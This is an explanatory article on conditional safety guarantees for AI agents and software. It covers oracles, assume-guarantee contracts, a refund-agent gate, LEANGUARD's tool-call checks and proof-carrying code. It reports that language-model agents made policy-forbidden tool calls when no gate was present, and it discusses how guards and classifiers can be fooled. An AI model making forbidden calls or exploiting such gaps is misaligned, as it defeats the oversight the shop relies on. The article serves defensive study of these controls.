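# How conditional safety guarantees are stated, read and misread when the oracle is imperfect

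## What a conditional safety guarantee says

A conditional safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system stays within stated limits if listed assumptions hold. Engineers have long proved such statements about aircraft controllers, compilers and operating systems. Researchers now prove them about AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to do things like change a booking or send money. Any of the assumptions can turn out to be false, and then the proof doesn't apply to the real system.

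In AI, the most delicate assumption is usually about an oracle, which is whatever the proof assumes gives correct answers. An oracle can be a proof checker, a test suite, a trained classifier, a reward model (a neural network that scores outputs roughly as people would) or a human judge. Some of these make mistakes often, but the proof is still valid because it assumes their answers are correct.

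### The refund agent

For example, an online shop might let an AI agent deal with its customers. The agent can look up orders and propose refunds, but it cannot make payments. Each proposal goes to a short program, the gate, which passes it to a classifier trained to judge whether a refund is authorised. The gate pays the refund if the classifier accepts the proposal, and otherwise pays nothing.

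An engineer can prove a theorem about a program as small as the gate. For every refund $r$:

$$\text{paid}(r) \Rightarrow \text{accepted}(r)$$

The shop's owner wants a different statement:

$$\text{paid}(r) \Rightarrow \text{authorised}(r)$$

The theorem alone does not deliver it. A broken classifier that accepted every request would leave the theorem true while the shop paid everyone who asked. What joins the two statements is one more assumption, that for every refund the agent proposes

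$$\text{accepted}(r) \Rightarrow \text{authorised}(r)$$

A checker with this property is sound, meaning that it never accepts something false. A single false acceptance by the oracle breaks the assumption, but false rejections do not. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. As they point out, a guard that blocks everything is sound. A classifier that turned away every customer, including the honest ones, would therefore satisfy the shop's safety guarantee.

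The word "authorised" also needs a definition. The specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe or correct, and here it might require that the customer bought the item within 30 days, returned it, and has had no earlier refund for it. If the shop forgets to exclude gift cards, the system will refund them even if the proof and the classifier are both perfect.

For the guarantee to hold, the gate must also be the only route to the shop's money, and it must pay the amount the classifier saw. The order records must be accurate, and the server must run the program the engineer analysed. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the refund agent, it includes the classifier and is much larger than the gate.

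Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a real gate of this kind in *LEANGUARD*. It intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. Because the gate applies explicit rules where the refund agent has a trained classifier, Sankar and colleagues could prove what the shop has to assume, that every call the gate allows satisfies the formal policy. The proof assumes that the gate's observations faithfully reflect the state of the company's systems and that every consequential call passes through the gate. They add that the formal policy covers only those written rules that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language-model tool drafted the formal policy and people corrected it by hand, but the proofs would not catch an error they missed.

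Sankar and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations about retail orders, flights and phone contracts. Five language models executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when working without the gate, and none with it. The strongest of the five also judged whether the agents had broken the plain-language rules, including in its own episodes. It still flagged 6.5% of the episodes in which the gate explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% with no gate. An audit of the 88 flagged episodes found that some flags were the judge's mistakes, such as 18 objections to roaming activations that the gate had rightly allowed because the phone was abroad. Other flags concerned rules that the formal policy left out. In others, the record of the customer's consent was wrong because a further model, standing in for a confirmation screen, had generated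 it incorrectly. The theorem held in all 88 episodes, and where the judge was right, the fault lay in the specification or in the evidence given to the gate.

### From the model to the deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, put the general pattern into one line:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

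The sign $\models$ means "satisfies", $\land$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The letters stand for the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | the model, a mathematical description that the proof is about | the gate as a set of states and steps, joined to a classifier that is right by definition |
| $x$ | material fixed before release, such as training data or a trained network | the classifier's weights and the labelled requests used to train and test it |
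| $w$ | the real system | the gate, classifier and payment service as they run |
| $e$ | the conditions the system meets in operation | the customers and whatever they write |
| $u$ | the combination of all four, $(w, e, m, x)$ | the running shop set beside its description |
| $\hat{G}$ | the abstract guarantee, a property proved of the model | in the model, the gate pays no unauthorised refund |
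| $A$ | the assumptions, a condition on $u$ | the real classifier makes no false acceptances, no other route to the money exists, and so on |
| $G$ | the operational guarantee, the same property claimed of the deployed system | in the shop, the gate pays no unauthorised refund |

$\hat{G}$ and $G$ are easy to confuse because they read almost the same in plain English. $\hat{G}$ is true of the model partly because the engineer modeled the classifier as error-free. In the shop, where the real classifier can make errors, $G$ depends on assumption $A$ to rule them out.

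Li and colleagues require that an assumption can either hold or fail. They excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because nothing would clearly count as a violation. Their example of a usable assumption is that the data a system meets in operation follow the same distribution as its training and calibration data. This assumption involves all four of $w$, $e$, $m$ and $x$, and statistical tests can refute it.

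Suppose the shop's classifier has a flaw and will accept a second refund on an order that the shop has already refunded. Then $A$ is false. The theorem about the model is still true, and so is the formula, because an implication with a false left-hand side holds whatever is on the right. But nobody can now use the formula to conclude anything about the shop. The shop may still be safe, perhaps because no customer has tried to claim twice or because the bank blocks duplicate payments. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. The assumption is necessary to the argument for safety, but a system can be safe even when the assumption is false. For the same reason, a deployment record with no unauthorised refunds for a year does not show that the classifier was sound.

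Luck of this sort protects a system less when someone is looking for the flaw. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), on proofs of computer security, lists four conditions under which an accepted proof covers the deployed system, including that the verifier is sound and that the model matches what the developer deployed. The proof establishes none of the four, and an adversary tests the match between model and deployment on the live system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), about commitments that bind AI agents, gives an everyday example of a mismatch in which a recorded payment can be within budget and satisfy the contract even though the service charged the customer additional fees.

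The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that this gap makes a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance impossible, even in theory. He held that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which cause physical machines to do things. In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that had published his paper, verification researchers replied that he had misrepresented their goals, since verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee.

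In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Paulson answers that the objection works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models and then use them to predict what real objects will do. Programmers routinely assume that the compiler and the hardware work, and Paulson says each such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not always by proof. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are fully verified. Its developers still test the code assumed correct in the proof, the configurations the proof does not cover, the kernel's timing, and whether the interface is the one they intended.

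Fetzer was right about the logic, and the formula above already accounts for his point, because the fit between model and machine is one of the conditions in $A$. How much this condition weakens the guarantee depends on what the model leaves out. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise thought that models of computers were unusually good and that the trouble lay with models of users and surroundings. Compared with these, he thought modelling a computer was "a piece of cake". The same applies to the refund agent, since the server will very probably execute the gate as written, but it is doubtful whether the classifier can tell an authorised refund from a persuasive but unauthorised request.

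### What "correct" means for an oracle

A proof checker is correct, in the mathematical sense, if it accepts a proof only when every step follows by the rules of the logic. People can prove that a given checker has this property, and the program can be small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts it at a few hundred lines of human-written code. The proof about the checker must itself be checked, which raises the same problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the usual reply, that a relatively small program is easier to verify than the large ones it is used to check. This reduces how much must be trusted without proof, but some trust is still required.

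A classifier is correct if it accepts the authorised refunds and no others, so the shop needs to specify exactly which refunds are authorised. Amer and colleagues prove that if a language model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output violates it. Policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when it runs, can be undecidable. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks everything it forbids also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

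This limit does not apply to the refund agent. Its gate inspects proposed payments of bounded length, and according to Amer and colleagues, exact enforcement is possible when outputs are bounded or when a monitor can observe and stop actions. The shop's difficulty comes earlier, in writing the policy down. If "authorised" means bought within 30 days and not yet refunded, a few lines of ordinary code can check it and the shop needs no classifier. The shop trained one because some cases depend on whether a photograph shows real damage, or whether a manager's email amounted to a promise. For those cases it has no formal definition to prove anything against, only the labels that its staff gave to past cases. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction for requirements written in natural language: in general, nobody can prove that a formal version is faithful in the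 way they can prove a verifier sound, so an authorised person has to judge whether to accept it.

The problem is worse for reward models. A developer trains one on human judgements, often comparisons between two answers, and uses its scores to measure quality. The scores can be correct only if there is a single underlying scale for them to match. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data cannot uniquely identify such a scale, even with unlimited data, and that many learning methods are highly sensitive to what the developer assumes about how people's choices reflect their preferences. They also warn that a measure which tracks the intended quality in normal use may stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure. A developer could prove that an agent's outputs always score above some threshold, but this would not establish that the outputs are good, and it is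 hard to say what a proof of that would look like.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose conditional guarantees as the basis for AI safety in general. They define a "guaranteed safe" system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check, or else with a bound on the probability of failure.

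"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. Its scale for specifications runs from 0, no specification at all, to 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. The refund agent belongs at level 4, where the specification's high-level structure is written in logic but relies on neural networks for human concepts such as "authorised". The scale for verifiers runs to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a formal proof that the probability is zero as a special case. Even then, the probability is zero only relative to the world model.

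Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. They also want the result to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps. Where people are too hard to predict, the model can allow them a range of behaviours, and the verifier must then cover each one. The shop's engineer can do this for the gate by letting customers in the model write anything. This doesn't help with the classifier, because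 its accuracy depends on what customers write.

The reply seems right, but an explicit assumption can be just as false as a hidden one. The paper is also a research programme. Its eight examples, from translating code to stabilising the climate, outline what each component might contain, and several would need world models that nobody has.

The shop could already use one of Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestions. They note that engineers can sometimes formalise safety for a whole system when they cannot formalise correctness for one of its parts. For example, a rule against collisions is easier to state than what it means to recognise a pedestrian. The shop could likewise have the gate refuse to pay out more than £2,000 in a day. Proving that limit requires an accurate clock, a running total and control of every payment route, but it doesn't depend on the classifier, so the limit would hold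 even if the classifier were wrong about every request that day.

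## Writing the assumptions and the guarantee as a contract

The assumption $A$ in Li and colleagues' formula covers the whole shop, from the classifier to the bank. A condition that large is hard to check, so engineers divide it. They give each component a contract, which pairs assumptions about the component's surroundings with the guarantee the component gives when those assumptions hold. Then they prove that the contracts fit together. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

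### Origins

The method comes from work on concurrent programs. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified processes that communicate only by sending messages, giving each process a pair of assertions about the messages so far. If the first assertion held at every point before the latest message, the second must hold up to and including that message. The guarantee therefore extends one message further than the assumption, which makes some circular arguments safe.

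Programs that share memory are harder to handle, because one program can overwrite a value that another is using. Earlier researchers had proved each program correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones objected that this check comes too late, since it may expose a wrong assumption after people have built on it. He instead made interference part of the specification. A "rely-condition" describes what the programmer may assume about other programs, and a "guarantee-condition" limits what the program may do to them.

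*In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (Pnueli, 1984) brought the idea into temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". It uses triples of the form $\langle A \rangle M \langle G \rangle$, which are true if every system that contains the component $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $G$.

### When a component satisfies its contract

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) uses the modern definition, under which a component satisfies the contract $(A, G)$ if all its behaviours satisfy $A \Rightarrow G$. A behaviour is the full record of one run, and each one must either meet $G$ or violate $A$.

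Suppose the refund classifier's contract assumes that the order records are accurate and guarantees that the classifier accepts only authorised refunds. If a record wrongly shows that a customer returned a coat and the classifier accepts the claim, it has not broken the contract. It breaks the contract only if it accepts an unauthorised claim when the records are accurate.

A contract therefore gets easier to satisfy as its assumptions get stronger. If $A$ can never hold, every component satisfies the contract, including a classifier that accepts everything. So a proof that a component meets its contract means little until someone checks how much $A$ rules out.

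The definition also settles when one component can safely replace another. A contract $(A, G)$ refines $(A', G')$ if

$$(A' \Rightarrow A) \land \big((A \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow (A' \Rightarrow G')\big)$$

For the new contract to refine the old one, the new component must work wherever the old one did and deliver at least as much there. Suppose the shop buys a new classifier that makes fewer mistakes, but the supplier guarantees it only for requests in English. If the old contract also covered Polish, the new contract does not refine it, and the shop cannot carry its guarantee over, however good the new classifier's test scores are.

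### Composing two contracts

To see how contracts fit together, take three statements about the shop:

- $R$: the order records are accurate.
- $S$: the classifier accepts only authorised refunds.
- $P$: the gate pays only authorised refunds.

The classifier's contract is $(R, S)$ and the gate's is $(S, P)$. The gate cannot make $S$ true by itself, but the classifier guarantees it. This discharges the gate's assumption, which means that the engineer no longer has to assume $S$ separately. The classifier assumes $R$, which neither component guarantees, so $R$ remains an assumption of the whole, whose contract is $(R, P)$.

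For any two contracts $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$, the composed contract has these assumptions and guarantees:

$$\text{assumptions: } (A_1 \land A_2) \lor (A_1 \land \neg G_1) \lor (A_2 \land \neg G_2)$$

$$\text{guarantees: } (A_1 \Rightarrow G_1) \land (A_2 \Rightarrow G_2)$$

The line of assumptions is equivalent to requiring that both components' assumptions hold whenever both components keep their contracts. In the shop, the components keep their contracts when $R \Rightarrow S$ and $S \Rightarrow P$. Since $S$ then follows from $R$, the surroundings have to supply only $R$.

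The last step is to remove $S$, which concerns the inside of the system and means nothing to an outsider. This is easy here, but it can be hard when the statements involve time. Narter and colleagues work through an emergency-braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle. The vehicle's contract assumes that the supervisor keeps returning to its "moving" mode, and the supervisor guarantees this. The supervisor's own assumptions concern traffic, for example that the road ahead becomes clear again and again, and no component can guarantee those. Narter and colleagues' software for removing internal quantities is not always exact, but it errs on the safe side. The resulting contract may assume more about the surroundings than necessary, or guarantee less than the system delivers.

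They also give an operation, the quotient, that takes the contract wanted for the whole and the contract of one part, and returns the contract for the missing part. If the shop's contract is $(R, P)$ and the gate's is $(S, P)$, the quotient assumes that the records are accurate and the gate satisfies its contract, and it guarantees $R \Rightarrow S$. An engineer who has only the gate can therefore calculate what to require of a classifier before buying one.

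Composition can also reduce the amount of testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that brakes automatically, using a radar, a laser and a learned camera system to measure the distance to the car in front. The camera has no guarantee. The example assumes that the radar and laser makers guarantee accuracy under stated conditions, such as air free of rain and snow. Because the car uses the median of the three readings, two accurate sensors are enough, and a proof covers the 35% of situations in which both makers' conditions hold. Vin and colleagues could then spend all their simulated tests on the other 65%. After eight hours they could show that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the car as a whole for the same time and at the same confidence. The gain depends on the makers' guarantees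 being true, but all three sensors were simulated, so no real manufacturer made those guarantees.

Contracts help with large software systems mainly by making the proofs manageable. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split protocols that keep databases consistent into components, proved each component's contract separately, and combined the results into a proof of the whole protocol. They did this, partly by hand, for a protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB and was beyond the existing fully automatic tools for this kind of proof.

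### When each component relies on the other

In the shop, the chain of assumptions ends at the order records. Sometimes the chain is circular, and each component's guarantee depends on the other's. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) shows with a small example that such an argument may or may not be valid. One process controls a number $c$ and keeps setting it to the current value of $d$, while another controls $d$ and keeps setting it to that of $c$. Both numbers start at 0.

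The process for $c$ can guarantee that $c$ is always 0, assuming that $d$ is always 0, and the process for $d$ can guarantee the reverse. Together they keep both numbers at 0. But the process for $c$ can also guarantee that $c$ will eventually be 1, assuming that $d$ will eventually be 1, and the process for $d$ can again guarantee the reverse. Each assumption still matches the other process's guarantee, yet both numbers stay at 0 forever.

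The difference is in how the two guarantees can fail. If "always 0" fails, it fails at a definite moment, and the first process to change its number breaks its guarantee while its assumption still holds. "Eventually 1" never fails at a particular moment, because the number could still change later. A property that can fail only by being violated at some moment is, in a technical sense, a safety property. "The gate never pays an unauthorised refund" is a safety property, but "every honest customer is eventually paid" is not.

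Even for safety properties, the plain implication $A \Rightarrow G$ is not quite enough to justify the circular reasoning. If both numbers changed to 1 in the same step, both assumptions would be false and both implications true. Applying the composition formula above to the two "always 0" contracts leaves the assumption that at least one of the numbers stays at 0. Nothing outside the system can ensure this, because both numbers are internal.

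Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, therefore read a contract in the way that Misra and Chandy had: if the assumption holds for the first $n$ states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first $n+1$. The circle then unwinds into an induction. Both guarantees hold in the first state, with nothing assumed. So both assumptions hold there, so both guarantees hold in the second state, and so on. In general, let components with assumptions $E_1$ and $E_2$ guarantee $M_1$ and $M_2$ in this sense, and let $E$ be what the wider surroundings provide. If all of these are safety properties and

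$$E \land M_1 \land M_2 \Rightarrow E_1 \land E_2$$

then the composed system guarantees both $M_1$ and $M_2$ under $E$. The rule holds for more than two components, and Abadi and Lamport also give a version for guarantees that include "eventually", though the assumptions must still follow from the safety part of the guarantees. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* uses a related device: this 2022 work writes the time into each assumption, which gives the proof an order to follow and so keeps circular dependencies from making it unsound.

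The shop's two guarantees depend on each other, but this kind of circularity is safe. The gate never refunds an order twice, as long as the record lists every refund so far. The record lists every refund, as long as the gate has reported every refund so far. Both guarantees hold by induction if the record was complete when the gate started and is up to date before the gate handles each new request. If the shop runs two copies of the gate to save time, both can read the record before either has reported its refund, and a customer who claims twice at the same moment may be refunded twice.

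A deadlock is an example of the other kind. The classifier might wait for staff to look at difficult photographs while the staff wait for the classifier's score. Each is guaranteed to answer once the other has, and the customer never hears back. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) explains that every assumption in such a circle may be false, so no component is obliged to deliver. Its rule allows circular arguments if every possible circle contains at least one condition that is certain to hold anyway. The shop could provide one by requiring staff to decide within two days, even if no score has arrived.

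### The weakest assumption that suffices

An engineer often knows the guarantee a component must meet and wants to assume as little as possible about its environment. The weakest assumption rules out exactly the environments in which the component would violate the guarantee. Another component therefore satisfies this assumption if and only if the two components together meet the guarantee.

The assumption that the classifier is sound can be weaker than people expect. The classifier only has to avoid false acceptances until the gate reaches its daily limit of £2,000, because any further false acceptance costs the shop nothing.

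*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest assumption from a model that represents the component as a finite set of states with labelled steps between them.

1. Add an error state that the model enters whenever the guarantee fails.
2. Hide every step that the surroundings cannot observe.
3. Work backwards from the error state, and mark as an error any state from which the component could reach it without the surroundings being able to prevent it.
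4. Merge the states that the surroundings cannot tell apart, and treat a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
5. Place no restriction on sequences of steps that the component never performs.
6. Delete the error state. The remaining sequences are the ones that the surroundings may safely produce.

A learning algorithm can also find the assumption. It proposes one, a verification tool tests it, and the algorithm uses any counterexample to revise it. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the proposals converge on the weakest assumption unless an earlier one settles the verification question. On models of flight software, this method sometimes gave an answer where verifying the whole system at once had run out of time or memory.

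### An aircraft steered by a neural network

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied their procedure to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight on. The industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and must never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

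Nobody knows how to state mathematically what a camera will see on every taxiway in every light, so the researchers left out the camera and the network and modelled only the controller and the aircraft's movement. They divided position and angle into three ranges each. The model was safe if the network's estimates were always right. They then let the estimates take any value and computed the weakest assumption that restores safety.

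The version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates was far smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft: it had 7 states, and the model had 99. With a finer division into 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709. A laptop computed this larger assumption in about 82 seconds.

A second version of the assumption compares the estimates with the aircraft's true position, and it gives requirements that people can read. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and has turned between 11.66 and 35 degrees further right. The assumption allows the network to report the correct ranges for both, to report that the aircraft is near the centre but turned right, or to report that it is far to the right but pointing roughly straight. The last two reports are wrong but harmless, because the controller turns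 left in all three cases. Any other report could lead to a violation. An accuracy score would count all wrong reports alike, so it's a poor guide to whether this aircraft is safe.

The assumption is now precise, but it has not been proved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy it. They suggest using the readable requirements for training and testing, and using the version about estimates alone to check the network's output during operation. That version is stricter because a check made without the true position has to forbid more. Their guarantee also depends on the simplified model of how the aircraft moves. One contract may not suit all conditions, because *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions.

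### What published guarantees assume

Few published guarantees treat perception this carefully, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. They reviewed 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking or correcting systems while they run. In each paper, they looked for the guarantees, the assumptions behind them, whether stated or implied, and what happens if an assumption fails. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions.

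They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they developed from the papers and grouped into four categories. The shares below are of the 637 tags assigned in total.

| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | the environment, people, faults, and outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
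| Physical | physical dynamics, limits on actions, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions accompanied safety guarantees less often than they accompanied guarantees of performance or feasibility. Assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout, and usually described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. Most papers treated a network as another mathematical function. Li and colleagues cite a controller with a fully stated sensing assumption. Its safety proof allows at most $k$ missing measurements among any $m$ consecutive measurements.

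The percentages alone don't prove that assumptions are missing, because a system without a camera needs no assumption about one. Li and colleagues infer the gap from how widely engineers now use learned components. They caution that assigning tags is subjective, although they had a sample of 10–20% coded twice, and that the broad tag for model simplifications may have covered some assumptions about sensing. They searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably over-represents modelling work, and they left out research on security and on people working with machines. Some authors may also have known their assumptions and cut them to meet a page limit. The survey is decent evidence of what researchers write down but much weaker evidence of what engineers check in deployed systems.

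It ends with four recommendations:

- Authors should say whether a guarantee depends on the state in which the system starts, and if so, describe the permitted starting states.
- They should state the conditions on sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay or the minimum share of dangerous objects detected, and show how the result changes when these are tightened or relaxed.
- They should report measurable properties of any neural network, such as its calibration error or the conditions it was built for.
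- They should say where randomness enters, and separate the risk that the collected data were misleading from the risk of failure in operation.

### The refund agent's contract

A first attempt at the shop's contract might read:

> **Assumption:** the classifier works. **Guarantee:** customers do not receive refunds they are not entitled to.

This wording is too vague to rely on. The engineer may take "works" to mean 98% accuracy on last year's requests, while the owner takes it to mean that the classifier is never fooled. If a fraudulent claim gets through, the engineer can reply that the classifier still works, though not perfectly. And "entitled" could refer to the shop's rules, consumer law or common decency.

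A better contract first defines an authorised refund. A refund is authorised if the item is not a gift card and the customer bought it within the last 30 days, has returned it and has not already had a refund for it. If a claim depends on judgement, such as whether a photograph shows damage, the refund is authorised if at least two of three senior staff would approve it without seeing the classifier's answer. The guarantee is that the gate pays no unauthorised refund from the day of release until someone changes the gate, the classifier or the rules. It holds under the following assumptions.

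| Subject | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | When the gate starts, the order record lists every refund already paid. | A refund on an old bank statement that is missing from the record |
| Records | At each decision, the record correctly shows the purchase date, the return and any earlier refund. | An item marked as returned that never reached the warehouse |
| Payment route | Every payment from the refund account matches an acceptance in the gate's log, for the same order and amount. | A payment with no matching acceptance |
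| Software | The server runs the gate that the engineer analysed and the classifier that the staff tested. | Program files that differ from the approved copies |
| Scope | Every request that reaches the classifier is in English, has at most five photographs and concerns an order under £500. | A request outside these limits that reaches the classifier |
| Classifier | Within that scope, the classifier accepts only authorised refunds. | One accepted request that the panel would reject |

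The contract assumes nothing about the customers' honesty. They may write anything within the scope, and the classifier has to handle it.

The shop can enforce some of these assumptions. A few lines of code in the gate can reject requests over £500 or with too many photographs, but recognising English reliably may need another classifier, which would make errors of its own. The bank can refuse transfers that the gate has not signed, though the shop must then trust the bank's software instead of the rest of its own. The shop probably can't do more for the order records than compare them regularly with those of the warehouse and the bank.

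The assumption about the classifier is the only one that nobody knows how to prove. It is also almost certainly false if the shop handles tens of thousands of requests a year, since a trained classifier will sooner or later accept a request that the panel would reject. The vague contract hid this problem. Now that it is visible, the shop can narrow the scope, for instance by sending all damage claims to staff. It can replace "only authorised refunds" with a maximum error rate, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Or it can rely more on the daily limit, which does not depend on the classifier.

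## Attaching a proof that the recipient can check

The shop's engineer could analyse the gate because the shop wrote it. But many programs come from people the recipient has no reason to trust. Operating systems face this problem when users want to add their own code to the kernel, the part of the system with full control of the machine.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier of a kernel extension attach a formal proof that its code is safe. The kernel checks the proof before running the code. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) described the method for any computer that receives programs from untrusted sources. The recipient needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority to vouch for the program.

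### How proof-carrying code works

Suppose the shop buys a short program that calculates refunds by subtracting a handling fee $f$ from the price $p$. If the result is below zero, the program sets the refund to zero. The shop and the supplier would proceed as follows.

1. The shop publishes a safety policy. Here the policy is that if the price and the fee are not negative, the refund must lie between zero and the price.
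2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. Software at the shop, called a verification-condition generator, works out from the program and the policy exactly which statement the proof must establish.
4. A proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows the rules of the logic and that the last step is the statement from step 3.
5. If the checker accepts the proof, the shop runs the program at full speed, with no further checks. Otherwise the program never runs.

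The generator works backwards from the end of the program, where the refund must lie between 0 and $p$. The program can get there in two ways, so the statement has two parts:

$$\forall p, f \ge 0:\quad (p - f < 0 \Rightarrow 0 \le 0 \le p)\ \land\ (p - f \ge 0 \Rightarrow 0 \le p - f \le p)$$

Both parts follow from school algebra. For a larger program, the supplier may have to search a long time for a proof, but the checker only has to follow it.

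The shop must derive the statement itself, because a valid proof of a different statement would be useless to it. This also protects the shop if someone alters the program in transit. The generator then derives its statement from the altered program, and the original proof will usually fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy.

According to IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, the generator and the checker do not depend on the policy, so the shop could change its policy and keep both.

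### What the recipient still has to trust

The shop no longer has to trust the supplier, the supplier's compiler, or whatever person or tool found the proof. It still has to trust the policy, the rules of the logic, the generator, the checker, and the computer that runs them.

In the original form of proof-carrying code, the recipient takes the proof rules on trust, and these rules are easy to overlook. One rule might be that a program may safely read the memory at $x$ if $x$ points to an integer. A mistake in such a rule could let through an unsafe program whose proof follows every rule.

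In 2001 the computer scientist Andrew Appel proposed a stricter form, foundational proof-carrying code, which starts from a general logic and a mathematical description of the machine. It defines "points to an integer" in terms of what the memory contains, and the rule about reading through such a pointer must be proved as a theorem. The description of the machine's instructions moves from the generator's code into the policy. The proofs are harder, but the recipient has less to trust. *Keel*, by Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), describes the change as removing both the safety rules and their checker from the trusted base, though a checker for proofs in the general logic is still needed.

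### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

The Linux kernel lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF, for example to handle network traffic. A built-in analyser first checks that each program stays within its own memory and always finishes. The analyser is conservative, so it rejects some safe programs.

Cai and colleagues give the example of a program with 800 bytes of storage. It writes $n$ bytes at the start and then at most $800 - n$ more directly after them, so it can never write past byte 800. But the analyser keeps a separate range for each number and does not track how they are related. It calculates that the second write starts between byte 0 and byte 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. It therefore concludes that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

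The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su published in 2025, uses proofs to get such programs accepted. Suppose a program takes some route only if $P$ holds, and the analyser cannot establish a safety condition $C$ on that route. The kernel then builds the formula $P \land \neg C$, which holds whenever the program takes the route and violates $C$. Software outside the kernel searches for a proof that no values make the formula true, and a checker inside the kernel verifies the proof. For the program above, the proof has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. BCF and a similar system have allowed kernels to accept thousands of safe programs that the analyser alone would reject.

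The kernel's security now depends on BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C and applies 50 rules. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, some of which could make a kernel with BCF accept an unsafe program.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the checker never checks | 1 | It records some algebraic simplifications as true without working them out. |
| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule about products ignores overflow. |
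| Missing checks on the form of a statement | 4 | Rules meant for true-or-false formulas also accept numbers. |
| Memory errors | 2 | A search writes past the end of its storage. |

The unchecked steps are common, making up 7.2% of all proof steps for the 361 program files in BCF's evaluation. One of them is the step $n + (800 - n) = 800$ in the example. BCF correctly accepted that program, but it had not checked the fact that the whole proof depends on.

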